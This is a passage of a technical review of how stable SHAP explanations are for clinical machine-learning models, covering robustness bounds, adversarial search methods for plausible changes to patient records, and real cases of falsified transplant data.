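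However, the rankings barely changed. The median rank correlation stayed above 0.979, and the top three features were typically the same. Patel also counted a change as "large" if it exceeded 95% of the changes from rerunning KernelSHAP with a different random seed, so some large changes may have been small in absolute terms. The predicted probability may have changed even when the predicted class did not, and the banding also altered the ages in the background data. Still, the experiment shows that a shift in one feature's attribution need not reorder the list. Reordering also requires another feature with a similar attribution, such as BMI in the diabetes example.

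### Curvature in neural networks

Researchers first demonstrated fragile explanations on neural networks that classify images. Many of these explanations were gradients, which measure how fast the output would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested three explanation methods on 512 correctly classified photographs. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value slightly, the label did not change, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Changes designed to disrupt the explanations altered them considerably more. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, added random noise to handwritten digits and found that the explanations varied considerably even though the predicted probability barely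 moved.

Ghorbani and colleagues traced the effect to curvature. If an input changes by a small amount *δ*, its gradient changes by approximately *Hδ*, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of the output's second derivatives. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same for every input. They concluded that attacks on explanations require some non-linearity.

The diabetes example shows that this conclusion does not hold for SHAP. A linear model's gradient consists only of its weights. A feature's SHAP value in that model is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's reading and the background mean, so it changes whenever the reading does.

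Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made an image's explanation match a picture of their choice. They adjusted the image step by step to bring its explanation closer to that picture, while penalizing changes in the network's output. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the explanation for a photograph of a cat. The attack worked for six explanation methods, with 100 images each, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

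Their theory gives a geometric picture of the problem. All the images with exactly the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Someone who moves along a flat surface finds the gradient pointing the same way throughout, but on a sharply curved surface its direction can turn a long way in a few steps. For two points *p* and *p*<sub>0</sub> on the surface, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

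$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

where *h* is the direction of the gradient, *λ*<sub>max</sub> is the strongest curvature of the surface in that region, and *d*<sub>g</sub> is the distance between the points along the surface. The proof covers networks made of smooth units. Many networks instead use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Their surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

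These results do not carry over directly to SHAP, because SHAP uses the model's outputs, which do not jump at a kink even though the slope does. How much SHAP values shift depends on how steep the model is. Ghorbani and colleagues also showed that many tiny coordinated changes can have a larger combined effect when there are more inputs. An image has thousands of pixels, while the Sepsis ImmunoScore takes at most 22 inputs. Of the three main explanation methods they tested, integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. It averages the slopes along a path from a reference image to the one being explained, and its attributions, like SHAP values, add up to the difference in output between the two.

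A steep enough network can still move SHAP credit quickly. Suppose the sepsis rule replaces each cut-off with a ramp that rises from 0 at the cut-off to 1 at 0.1 units above it, and outputs the higher of the two ramps. A small ReLU network can compute this exactly. The patient with a lactate of 2.1 and a creatinine of 1.5 still gets SHAP values of 1 and 0, and the repeat sample still reverses them. Unlike the tree, though, each ramp has a finite slope of 10 per unit, so a change of 0.01 can no longer move all the credit. As the ramps get steeper, the network behaves more like the tree.

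### A limit on how far SHAP values can move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, turned this dependence on steepness into a guarantee. Under marginal removal,

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\; L\; \|x-x'\|_2$$

Here, *x* and *x′* are the original and changed records, and *ϕ(x)* and *ϕ(x′)* are their lists of SHAP values. The double bars with a subscript 2 mean Euclidean distance, *d* is the number of features, and *L* is the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input.

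In the proof, marginal removal inserts the same background values into both versions of the patient's record, so the hybrid records differ only where the patient's own values differ. Each average output *v(S)* therefore changes by at most *L* times the change in the record. A SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, *v(S* ∪ {*i*}*)* and *v(S)*. One can rise while the other falls, so a SHAP value can change by at most twice that amount. If all *d* SHAP values changed by this much, the distance between the two lists of SHAP values would be √*d* times the change in each one.

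For the diabetes model in log-odds, *L* is the length of the weight vector, √(0.8² + 0.8² + 0.5²) = 1.24. The record moved by √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. With three features, the SHAP values can move by at most 2 × √3 × 1.24 × 0.14, or about 0.61. They actually moved by √(0.08² + 0.08²), or about 0.11.

The limit is more than five times too high because it combines several worst cases that can't all happen here. The factor √*d* allows for a maximum shift in every SHAP value, but age did not change. The factor 2 allows for the outputs with and without a feature moving in opposite directions, but in a linear model the effects of the other features cancel out. *L* is the model's rate of change in its steepest direction, but this change left the output constant. For linear models under marginal removal, a sharper limit is the largest single weight times the size of the change in the record. Here that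 is 0.8 × 0.14, or 0.11, which matches the shift that occurred.

The bound's looseness matters for rankings. The diabetes patient's top feature stays the same as long as the SHAP values for glucose and BMI each change by less than 0.04. The proof shows that each SHAP value changes by at most 2*L* times the change in the record, so it guarantees the order only for changes below 0.016 standard deviations, or about half a milligram per decilitre if only glucose changes. It actually takes a combined change of at least 0.07 standard deviations for the two features to have equal SHAP values.

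The guarantee is no help for the sepsis network with ramps. *L* is 10 and the record moved by 0.14, so the guarantee limits the shift in SHAP values to 4.0. But each of the two values must lie between −1 and 1, so the pair could never shift by more than 2.8. The actual shift was 1.4.

Under conditional removal, *L* + 2*BM* replaces *L*. *B* is the largest absolute value the model's output can have, which is 1 for a probability. *M* is an upper limit on how much the distribution of the unknown features changes per unit of change in the known ones, measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest possible difference between an event's probability under the two distributions.

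The extra term appears because a new glucose reading now changes both the model's input and which background patients count as similar. In the earlier version of the diabetes example, where glucose and BMI had a correlation of 0.5, conditional removal gave them SHAP values of 0.82 and 0.70. The second set of measurements swaps these values, so each changes by 0.12, compared with 0.08 under marginal removal.

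The log-odds in this model have no maximum, so *B* exists only on the probability scale. On that scale *L* is 0.31, because the slope of the logistic curve is at most 0.25. For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues give a formula for *M*, which gives 0.58 here. *L* + 2*BM* is then 1.46, and the limit for the same change in the record rises from 0.15 to 0.72, or 72 percentage points of risk. *M* grows without bound as the correlation between two features approaches 1. In a real dataset, systolic and diastolic pressure, or several blood markers of kidney function, could have correlations close to 1.

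Lin and colleagues checked the theorem on a logistic regression with four simulated features, using 2,500 pairs of original and changed records at each size of change. The shifts in SHAP values always stayed within the theorem's limit, and conditional removal produced the largest ones. When two features were perfectly correlated, the limit for conditional removal was infinite, although the observed shifts were finite. They also compared Shapley's way of averaging with alternatives whose shares add up to the same total and never exceed a feature's largest contribution. Shapley's was the least sensitive by one standard measure, so a different rule for sharing credit would not obviously help.

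The theorem does not cover decision trees, because a tree's output can jump from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily small distance and so has no finite *L*. This excludes the Sepsis ImmunoScore and the Southampton discharge model. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) derived a related guarantee for their own stability score and found that it held in all 720 cases they checked on tree-based models. However, the guarantee requires the SHAP values to change at a limited rate near the record. A check of this kind cannot rule out jumps, because any finite sample of changed records has a largest observed rate, even if the values jump somewhere between two of them.

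### A guarantee for most pairs of patients

A model may be steep in only a few places, in which case a single worst-case constant describes it badly. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, therefore ask how often two similar patients get similar outputs. They draw two records at random from the data and consider only pairs no more than a distance *r* apart. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz if

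$$P\bigl(|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \;\big|\; \|x-x'\| \le r\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

For example, when *α* = 0.01, the outputs for at least 99% of similar pairs of records differ by at most *L* times the distance between them.

They define an explanation method's astuteness in the same way, as the probability that the explanations of two similar records differ by no more than *λ* times the distance between the records. For SHAP with Euclidean distance, they prove that astuteness is at least 1 − *β* when *λ* = 2√*d* *L*. This is the same multiplier as in the theorem on marginal removal, but the bound now applies to most pairs instead of all of them.

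The weak point is *β*, which is at least as large as *α* and may be much larger. The proof treats a feature as unknown by setting it to zero, so the model must also behave smoothly on records with zeroed features. Its behavior on real pairs of patients may be little evidence of this. *β* approaches *α* only under an extra assumption about how rarely these zeroed records occur in the data.

Khan and colleagues tested two neural networks, a linear classifier and a support vector machine on seven datasets. In all 28 combinations, SHAP's astuteness exceeded the theorem's minimum, by an average of 0.04 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment, they trained the same network with a strict limit on its steepness, a looser limit or none. Under the strict limit, all the similar pairs met the standard at a smaller *λ*. However, the tests against the theorem set *r* to the median distance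 between training records, so about half of all pairs counted as similar. That is a much looser definition than a clinician would use when comparing two blood samples from one patient.

They did not test trees, though a probabilistic guarantee could in principle cover them. Pairs on opposite sides of a threshold would count as exceptions, which *α* allows for, and the rest would be unaffected. The guarantee would then be weakest for patients with a reading close to a cut-off, who need it most. It also would not protect against an attacker, who can choose a pair from among the exceptions.

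### Robust predictions and robust explanations

As these theorems suggest, a model's predictions and explanations are both robust if it has a small Lipschitz constant everywhere, because its outputs and SHAP values can then only change slowly. But people often call a prediction robust when no small change to the patient's record would alter it, and this does not guarantee a robust explanation.

Adding a third condition to the original sepsis rule shows why. The output is now also 1 if systolic pressure is below 90, and the reference patient's pressure is normal. A patient with a pressure of 77 gets an output of 1 whatever the lactate and creatinine readings are, and would still get it if the pressure reading were off by 10 points. With a lactate of 2.1 and a creatinine of 1.5, SHAP gives half the credit to pressure and half to lactate. If those readings change to 2.0 and 1.6, lactate's half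 goes to creatinine, even though the low pressure alone is enough to keep the prediction the same.

The explanation changes because some of the hybrid records contain the reference patient's normal pressure, and on those records the output does depend on lactate and creatinine. Testing the prediction only shows how the model behaves on inputs close to the patient's, but SHAP values also depend on how it behaves on inputs much further away.

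*VARSHAP* (2025) shows the same dependence with simulated patients. It compared two datasets in which the same formula linked the inputs to the outcome for everyone near a particular patient. In the second dataset, a distant group followed a different formula. The patient's SHAP values differed between the two datasets, and one of them became negative. The experiment changed the model rather than the patient's record, but it confirms that a patient's explanation can depend on how the model treats very different people.

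There is some evidence that more confident predictions tend to have steadier SHAP values. Zhu and colleagues calculated how far the SHAP values in a random forest could move if two extra training cases with unknown outcomes fell into its leaves. On four datasets, the rank correlations between confidence and the range of possible SHAP values were between −0.46 and −0.74. These were changes to the training data, however, so the correlations may not hold for changes to a patient's record.

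Some experiments that appear to test the claim directly let the prediction change. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that SHAP values drifted under attack even when a model's overall discrimination changed by only a few percentage points. But discrimination is measured across a whole dataset, so individual predictions may have changed considerably. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) compared records with their nearest counterfactuals, which are similar records that receive a different prediction. Local accuracy requires SHAP values to change when the prediction does, so a shift does not show that the explanation is less robust than the prediction.

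*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) objects to the common practice of adding noise to an input and blaming the explanation method for any change in the explanation. In one of the paper's image tests, barely visible noise caused the network to misclassify about half of the altered images. The paper proposes comparing explanations only when both the inputs and the outputs are close, which separates the robustness of the explanation method from that of the network. The proposal was tested on images, but its requirement that outputs be close is the same as the tolerance *τ* in the clinical version of the attack.

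If the SHAP values change only slightly, however, the prediction can't change much. The change in the prediction equals the sum of the changes in the SHAP values, so it is at most √*d* times the Euclidean distance between the two explanations, where *d* is the number of inputs. For a model with 22 inputs, if that distance is 0.05, the log-odds can change by at most 0.23. The prediction can still change when only the ranking of the SHAP values stays the same. Halving the diabetes patient's glucose and BMI readings, for example, lowered the risk but kept the ranking.

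## How plausible changes to a patient record are found

With three features, a person can work out by hand which readings to alter so that BMI ranks above glucose. A model with 22 inputs has far more combinations of values, and most of them describe a patient who could not exist. Researchers therefore specify the change they want and which records they would accept as plausible, then use a computer to search for records that meet both conditions.

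### The search as an optimisation problem

A prediction-level search usually looks for the smallest change that moves the output across a decision threshold *t*. For a patient whose risk is above the threshold, that means

$$\min_{x' \in P(x)} \|x'-x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < t$$

The explanation-level version maximises the shift in the attributions while the output stays within *τ* of its original value. Both searches are confined to *P(x)*, the set of plausible perturbations, which is a list of conditions on the new record:

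$$P(x)=\{x' : |x'_j-x_j|\le \varepsilon_j,\;\; l_j\le x'_j\le u_j,\;\; x'_j\in V_j,\;\; c(x')=0\}$$

For each feature *j*, *ε*<sub>j</sub> is the largest change allowed, which is zero for a fixed feature. The limits *l*<sub>j</sub> and *u*<sub>j</sub> are the lowest and highest values a patient could have, and *V*<sub>j</sub> is the set of values the field accepts, such as 0 and 1. The last condition represents equations that relate features to each other, such as BMI being weight divided by height squared.

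How the shift in SHAP values is measured matters as much as the limits on changes to the record. A large Euclidean distance between two sets of SHAP values can leave the feature ranking unchanged, so a search meant to replace the top feature should maximise how far another feature's SHAP value exceeds that of the original top feature.

### What makes a change plausible

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) attributes the lack of effective attacks on tabular models to three properties of the data, all of which are found in patient records: categorical features, features that cannot change, and relationships between features.

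Age and blood group are fixed. Other features can change in only one direction. The number of past pregnancies can rise but not fall, and a smoker can become a former smoker but not someone who has never smoked. These rules apply to the patient, but errors in the record can violate them, as when a clerk mistypes a date of birth. Whoever sets the limits has to decide whether the test should cover changes in patients or errors in their records.

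Physiological ranges need two layers, one for values that are possible and a narrower one for values that would look unremarkable in a given patient and setting. A systolic pressure of 77 mmHg is possible, and it is common in intensive care. But most nurses would repeat the measurement if they saw it in a healthy person at a routine check-up, so a perturbation that produced it there would not be plausible.

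Whole-number fields can change only in whole units and yes/no fields can only flip, so one wrong entry can change a score more than any laboratory error. The MELD score, which ranks people waiting for a liver transplant by urgency, assigns patients on dialysis a creatinine of 4.0 mg/dL. If a patient's creatinine is actually 1.0, wrongly recording dialysis adds about 13 points on a scale from 6 to 40.

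Linked values have to change together, because a record with a higher BMI but the same weight and height is inconsistent. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, 2023) addresses the same problem in credit-card fraud, where attackers control some raw features but the model also uses many quantities calculated from them. Its method changes the raw features and carries each change through to the derived ones. For a patient record, this means changing the weight and recalculating the BMI, or changing the creatinine and recalculating the estimate of kidney function.

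Many links between values in a patient record are only statistical. Systolic and diastolic pressure tend to rise together, but neither can be calculated from the other, so a record can look odd even when each value is within its own range. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) proposes comparing an altered record with real records from the class the model now predicts, instead of with all ordinary records. For example, a systolic pressure of 95 would not stand out among patients with sepsis, but it might among patients the model predicts to be well.

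A plausible change must also fit the patient's earlier entries. An adult's height does not change between visits, and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects about three months of glucose levels, cannot halve in a week. *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* (Watson and Al Moubayed, 2021) describes LAVA, an attack built for sequences of health records. LAVA scores each entry by its influence on the output, avoids entries where an expert would easily notice a change, and changes as few entries as possible.

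### Why an equal allowance is a poor model of plausibility

Many experiments standardise the features and replace all these limits with one, letting each feature change by up to the same fraction of its standard deviation. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) allowed 0.3 standard deviations per feature in tests on computer-security data. The table applies that limit to a patient record, using illustrative standard deviations.

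| Feature | One standard deviation | Allowed change | What the change would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 30 mg/dL | 9 mg/dL | Within the permitted error of a home meter |
| BMI | 7 points | 2.1 points | About 6 kg at a height of 1.70 m |
| Age | 15 years | 4.5 years | A different date of birth |
| On dialysis (10% of patients) | 0.3 | 0.09 | A value the field cannot hold |

The limit is too strict for glucose, too loose for weight if the last visit was a week ago, and meaningless for dialysis. A real change in the dialysis field is 3.3 standard deviations, so a test with this limit would never include a false tick for dialysis, which matters more for a liver patient than any other false tick.

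An allowance based on the standard deviation can be too large for skewed measurements. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is low in most people and very high in a few. If those few push the standard deviation to 80 mg/L, a healthy patient's reading would be allowed to move from 3 to 27 mg/L, from normal to a level that suggests inflammation. The allowance also depends on which other patients are in the dataset, so the same reading could vary more in a test on intensive-care patients than in a test on outpatients.

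Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that their changes may produce invalid combinations, and they leave realistic limits to future work. *Explainability in action* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods on healthcare data, likewise lists perturbation ranges fitted to each biomarker and code as a task for later research. Laboratories already have a suitable starting point, the reference change value. It is the smallest difference between two results that measurement error and a person's normal variation would rarely produce. At the usual 95% level it equals

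$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{CV_a^2+CV_i^2}$$

where *CV*<sub>a</sub> is the percentage variation of the assay and *CV*<sub>i</sub> is the percentage variation within one person. If these are 2% and 5% for fasting glucose, the result is 15%, or about 19 mg/dL for a reading of 130. A change smaller than that is one most doctors would accept without comment.

### Gradient steps for neural networks

A neural network's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the record alters the output fastest. The simplest attack uses the gradient to choose whether to raise or lower each feature, then changes every feature by the maximum allowed amount in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the record back within the allowed limits if it has left them.

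An attack on the explanation follows the gradient of the explanation's shift instead. Baniecki and Biecek write the step used by Ghorbani and colleagues as

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x g(f,x_i)\bigr)$$

where *α* is the step size and *g* here stands for a single number that measures the shift. For SHAP with marginal removal, the calculation is long but not difficult. Each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the network's outputs on hybrid records, so its gradient is the matching weighted sum of the network's gradients on those records. A penalty discourages steps that move the prediction by more than *τ*.

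The method returns a patient record to the permitted set by restoring the original age, clipping each reading to its allowed range, rounding values that must be whole numbers and recalculating BMI. Rounding can undo the attack, so the finished record has to be run through the model again. The method requires the network's weights and, for SHAP, the background data.

The step size of an attack can change how robust a model appears. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a small network with ten steps of various sizes and scored its robustness as its average accuracy over attacks of increasing strength. On one dataset the score was 0.776 with steps of 0.005 and 0.674 with steps of 0.10. Ten steps of 0.005 can move a feature by at most 0.05, but the test allowed changes of up to 0.3. The network scored higher with the smaller steps because the search never reached that limit.

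### Boundary search for forests

HopSkipJump is an attack that needs only the model's predicted class. It starts from a record that the model classifies differently from the patient's, then changes that record to bring it closer to the patient's. Karikari (2026) used it on a random forest that predicts diabetes.

For example, the sepsis rule from earlier outputs 1 if lactate is above 2.0 or creatinine is above 1.5, and the patient has a lactate of 2.1 and a creatinine of 1.5. Suppose the search starts from a healthy record with 1.0 for both, where the output is 0. It tests the midpoint of the line between the two records, then keeps testing the midpoint of whichever half contains the change of class. After four tests, the search has narrowed the change to a lactate between 1.96 and 2.03.

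Next, the search makes small random changes around that point and has the model classify each result. Changes that raise lactate tend to give class 1 and changes that lower it tend to give class 0, while small changes to creatinine make no difference. The search averages the changes, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, to get a direction along the lactate axis. It takes a step in the direction that keeps the new class, runs another midpoint search back towards the patient's record, and repeats. It ends near a lactate of 2.0 and a creatinine of 1.5, which is 0.1 away from the patient's record.

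HopSkipJump needs many queries, and the direction in which to change the record is harder to estimate when there are more features. It also searches for a changed prediction, so it cannot show whether the explanation could change while the prediction stays the same.

*Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) describes a genetic search, which keeps the best candidates in each round and varies and recombines them for the next. Its score combines the distance between the old and new SHAP values with the change in their order. The search needs access to the SHAP values but not to gradients, so it also works on tree-based models.

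### Greedy search over raw features

Karikari used a greedy search over the raw features (values in their original units, before standardisation) for logistic regression models of heart disease and stroke. A basic greedy search tries every permitted change, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats until it succeeds or runs out of changes.

Suppose the decision threshold is 50% for the diabetes patient, whose risk is 53%, and the search can lower glucose by up to 6 mg/dL and weight by up to 2 kg. The largest allowed glucose change lowers the log-odds by 0.16, and the largest weight change lowers them by 0.08. The search selects the glucose change, which reduces the risk to 49%. Glucose's SHAP value is now 0.64, below BMI's 0.72, so this one edit changes both the decision and the top feature.

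Working in raw units makes the plausibility limits easy to enforce, for example by keeping the number of pregnancies a whole number. The search needs either the model's weights or enough queries to measure each change's effect. In a linear model whose features can vary independently, the effects on the log-odds add up, so making the changes with the largest effects first crosses the threshold with the fewest edits.

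That reasoning fails when features interact. If the sepsis patient has a lactate of 2.1 and a creatinine of 1.6, the output stays at 1 unless both are lowered to their cut-offs. A greedy search that tries one feature at a time stops because neither edit alone changes the output.

Another approach borrows values from real cases. In *FIMBA*, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) attacked models that classify gene-expression data. For each sample, they found the most similar real sample that the model had misclassified, then moved a few features most of the way towards its values. They chose the features by SHAP value, and needed only ten samples to rank them. The attack requires data and queries to the model, but no gradients. On a patient record, however, the features with the largest SHAP values may include age, which is fixed. Karikari also found that successful attacks relied on easily changed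 inputs rather than the most important ones.

### How a weak search makes a model look robust

When a model gives no gradient, an attacker can try to estimate one by changing a feature slightly and dividing the change in the model's error by the size of the step. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) does this one feature at a time. On a tree, the estimated gradient is usually zero because such a small step rarely crosses a cut-off. For example, with a lactate of 2.1 and a creatinine of 1.5, raising or lowering lactate by 0.001 leaves the sepsis rule's output at 1, although a cut-off is only 0.1 away.

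Rajhans and Khawarev measured the consequences on XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees. On a dataset of phishing websites, the model had an accuracy of 0.981 without an attack and a robustness score of 0.980 under ZOO. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error, lowered the score to 0.362, and HopSkipJump lowered it to 0.653. ZOO had about 980 queries per record at each attack strength, compared with 150 for Square Attack, and extending ZOO from 20 rounds to 200 made no difference.

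A random forest averages many trees, so its output changes in more and smaller steps, and ZOO did somewhat better against it. A researcher who ran only ZOO would still have recommended the boosted trees as the safer model, but the results from Square Attack show the reverse on this dataset.

SHAP values for tree models are also flat between cut-offs, so a gradient search for a shifted explanation fails for the same reason. Someone with access to the trees can search the cut-offs directly. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) do this for predictions rather than explanations, searching combinations of leaves, one from each tree, for the closest combination that changes the class. They use a greedy method because there are too many combinations to check. Even if each of 22 inputs could fall into only three intervals, there would be about 31 billion combinations.

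Finding one plausible altered record that distorts the SHAP explanation is enough to show that the explanation is unstable. Failing to find one is weak evidence of stability unless the search was exhaustive, so the strength of any stability claim depends on how thorough the search was.

### Who could alter a record, and why

Mia and Pritom match levels of access to roles. A model's developer can see everything inside it, an auditor has partial access or can only query it, and an ordinary user can only query it. A nurse at the bedside is an ordinary user but may also see the SHAP values, which show which readings matter most to the score. Patients and billing staff often see neither the score nor the SHAP values. They might still build a substitute model and develop an attack on it to use against the real one. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical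 Deep Learning Systems* that such attacks often transfer, but their examples are image classifiers built from a few standard networks. A model that a hospital has fitted to its own patients may be harder to imitate.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) gives the fullest account of why someone might alter the data an algorithm receives. American clinics already choose billing codes with an insurer's software in mind. Some "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. Others choose among accurate codes. For example, the Endocrine Society advised its members to list the component diseases instead of metabolic syndrome when billing for patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject metabolic syndrome and obesity together. A doctor convinced that a patient needs an opioid might add phrases that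 lower an algorithm's risk score. A drug company might adjust the data that an algorithm uses to judge a trial.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that such inputs closely resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that measures against them could do more harm than good. The opioid example supports this, because if the algorithm is wrong about the patient, the doctor's edit may lead to the right treatment. But the edit also leaves a false record for the next doctor.

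The nearest documented cases concern transplant waiting lists. In *The Silence of Organizations*, Zeier (2021) describes how doctors at some German centres manipulated the inputs to the MELD score so that their own patients would receive livers sooner. Prosecutors focused on 26 of 91 cases at Göttingen from 2010 and 2011. Transplant staff could enter data directly into the allocation database, and few other people knew enough to check it. Zeier considers the shortage of organs the main trigger, along with competition between centres and deference to senior surgeons, and reports that financial gain usually could not be shown. Germany's Federal Court of Justice later upheld a surgeon's acquittal of attempted homicide.

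The Irish Times' *Doctors suspended over suspected falsified dialysis records* reported that the hospital in Leipzig had wrongly listed 37 patients as needing dialysis. At Göttingen, investigators discovered the scale of the falsification when they noticed that many patients with supposed kidney problems had normal levels of urea, which builds up when kidneys fail, according to New Matilda's *German Organ Racket Busted*. The falsified records did not meet the condition that related values must agree, but for a time this made no difference.

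A Texas case concerns the opposite aim. In January 2026, a grand jury indicted a Houston transplant surgeon for false entries that allegedly made patients ineligible for donor livers, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, announced in *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*. *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026) reports that patients and some of their own care teams allegedly did not know. The case was still in court that August, with the allegations unproven. A simple range check would have rejected one entry at the hospital, which specified a 300-pound toddler as the required donor, according to Law & Crime, citing the Justice Department.

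These cases show that people with access and a motive do falsify clinical inputs, but none involved a machine-learning model or an explanation. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care in 2019, and there appears to be no documented case since of anyone altering a patient record to change its SHAP values. In all the known cases, people wanted to change the output, such as a payment, a prescription or a place on a list. Someone might want to alter only the explanation, for example to make an alert look trivial so that colleagues dismiss it, but this is conjecture.

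### Easier ways to do harm, and accidents

It is far-fetched to expect a malicious insider to attack a model's explanations, because anyone who can edit a record has simpler ways to hurt a patient than searching for a tiny change in glucose that reorders the SHAP values. They could delete an allergy, change a dose or replace the whole laboratory result. The German doctors needed no algorithm and paid little attention to whether their changes were plausible.

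The usual reply is that errors of the same size occur without an attacker. Both people and software can cause them. *Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that an upgrade to the record system at NYU Langone Health altered a model's inputs, and that a monitoring system caught the change. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues caution, however, that the noise in their attack on an image of a mole had almost no chance of arising by accident, because it required a precise pattern across thousands of pixels.

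The diabetes patient's record has only a few inputs, and the odds of a reversal are easy to calculate. Suppose that repeat readings of glucose and BMI vary independently and normally around the recorded values, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the standardised scale (3 mg/dL for glucose and 0.7 points for BMI). Glucose's SHAP value then exceeds BMI's by 0.08 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so BMI ranks first in about 24% of repeats. In about 7% of repeats, BMI ranks first and the predicted risk stays within one percentage point of the original. For the patient with SHAP values of 1.20 and 0.32, the same variation would almost never reverse the order.

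The reply therefore holds for patients whose leading features are nearly tied, but it weakens as an attack requires more readings to move in a particular pattern. A hospital worried about accidents needs to know how often ordinary variation would shift an explanation, which can be estimated by changing the readings at random. A deliberate search finds only the worst case within the limits.

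## What tests on medical models have measured

Karikari attacked three clinical models, limiting the input changes to plausible ones. The attacks used HopSkipJump on the random forest for diabetes and a greedy search on the logistic regressions for heart disease and stroke.

The successful attacks also changed the SHAP values enough to replace the top feature, as Karikari illustrates with the diabetes model. A clinician who opened such a record would see a different feature listed as the main reason for the prediction. The example shows that this can happen under plausible limits, but not how often, and it does not cover the heart disease and stroke models.

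### Shifts that follow from a changed prediction

Both attacks aimed at the prediction, so the study measures the shift in SHAP values as a consequence. Some shift was unavoidable, because by local accuracy the SHAP values must sum to the new prediction minus the average. A simple comparison separates this forced shift from any credit that moved between features:

$$\sum_i |\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)| \;\ge\; |f(x')-f(x)|$$

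The left side is the total change in all the SHAP values, and the right side is the smallest total change that the new prediction allows. The two sides are equal if all the SHAP values that change move in the same direction.

In the earlier greedy search on the diabetes patient, lowering glucose by 6 mg/dL cut its SHAP value from 0.80 to 0.64 and left the other SHAP values unchanged. Both sides equal 0.16, so no credit moved to BMI, but BMI still became the top feature. When the patient's glucose and BMI readings swapped values, the left side was again 0.16, but the right side was zero. The ranking changed in the same way both times, but only the swap left the risk estimate unchanged.

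When a greedy attack targets a logistic regression explained in log-odds with marginal removal, every SHAP value that changes moves in the same direction as the prediction, because the attack keeps only edits that push the log-odds that way. In a forest of decision trees, SHAP values can move in opposite directions, because crossing one cut-off can raise one feature's SHAP value and lower another's. If an attack on the prediction also changes the top-ranked feature, that is therefore weak evidence that someone could change which feature ranks first without changing the prediction.

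### Mutable features and important features

Karikari found that successful attacks exploited highly mutable inputs rather than those with the greatest global importance. Global importance usually means a feature's average absolute SHAP value over many patients, whereas an attacker needs a large effect from a permitted change. In a linear model, that effect is the feature's weight times the largest permitted change.

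The table compares the two for the diabetes model, assuming normally distributed inputs and the limits from the greedy search (6 mg/dL of glucose and 2 kg of weight).

| Feature | Global importance | Largest permitted change (standard deviations) | Largest effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| BMI | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Age | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Glucose and BMI are equally important to the model's predictions, but glucose is twice as useful to an attacker. Age also accounts for a good part of the predictions, but it is of no use to an attacker.

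The finding follows partly from the method, since an attack that isn't allowed to change age can't succeed by changing it. It is still useful in practice, because a hospital that double-checks only the inputs at the top of a global importance chart may be checking inputs that nobody could plausibly alter.

Some attacks on the linear models pushed inputs to the edge of their permitted range, whereas the attack on the forest made small changes across the record. A nurse has a fair chance of noticing a reading at its limit, but several slightly altered readings look like ordinary measurements.

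Results from gene-expression models seem at first to contradict Karikari. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi's attack, FIMBA, uses SHAP importance to choose which genes to alter. They tested it on five types of model, including random forests and XGBoost. One dataset held 18,673 tissue samples, which the models classified as cancerous or not. The other held 50,000 samples drawn from lung cells of 19 people who had died with COVID-19 and seven controls. Altering genes chosen by SHAP value reduced accuracy earlier than altering genes chosen at random, although with both approaches most of the loss came after more than 400 genes had been altered.

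The two findings are consistent because gene-expression data have no feature that, like age, is harder to change than the others. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi scaled every gene to between −1 and 1, and any gene could vary within that range. If all features are equally easy to change, the important ones are the natural targets.

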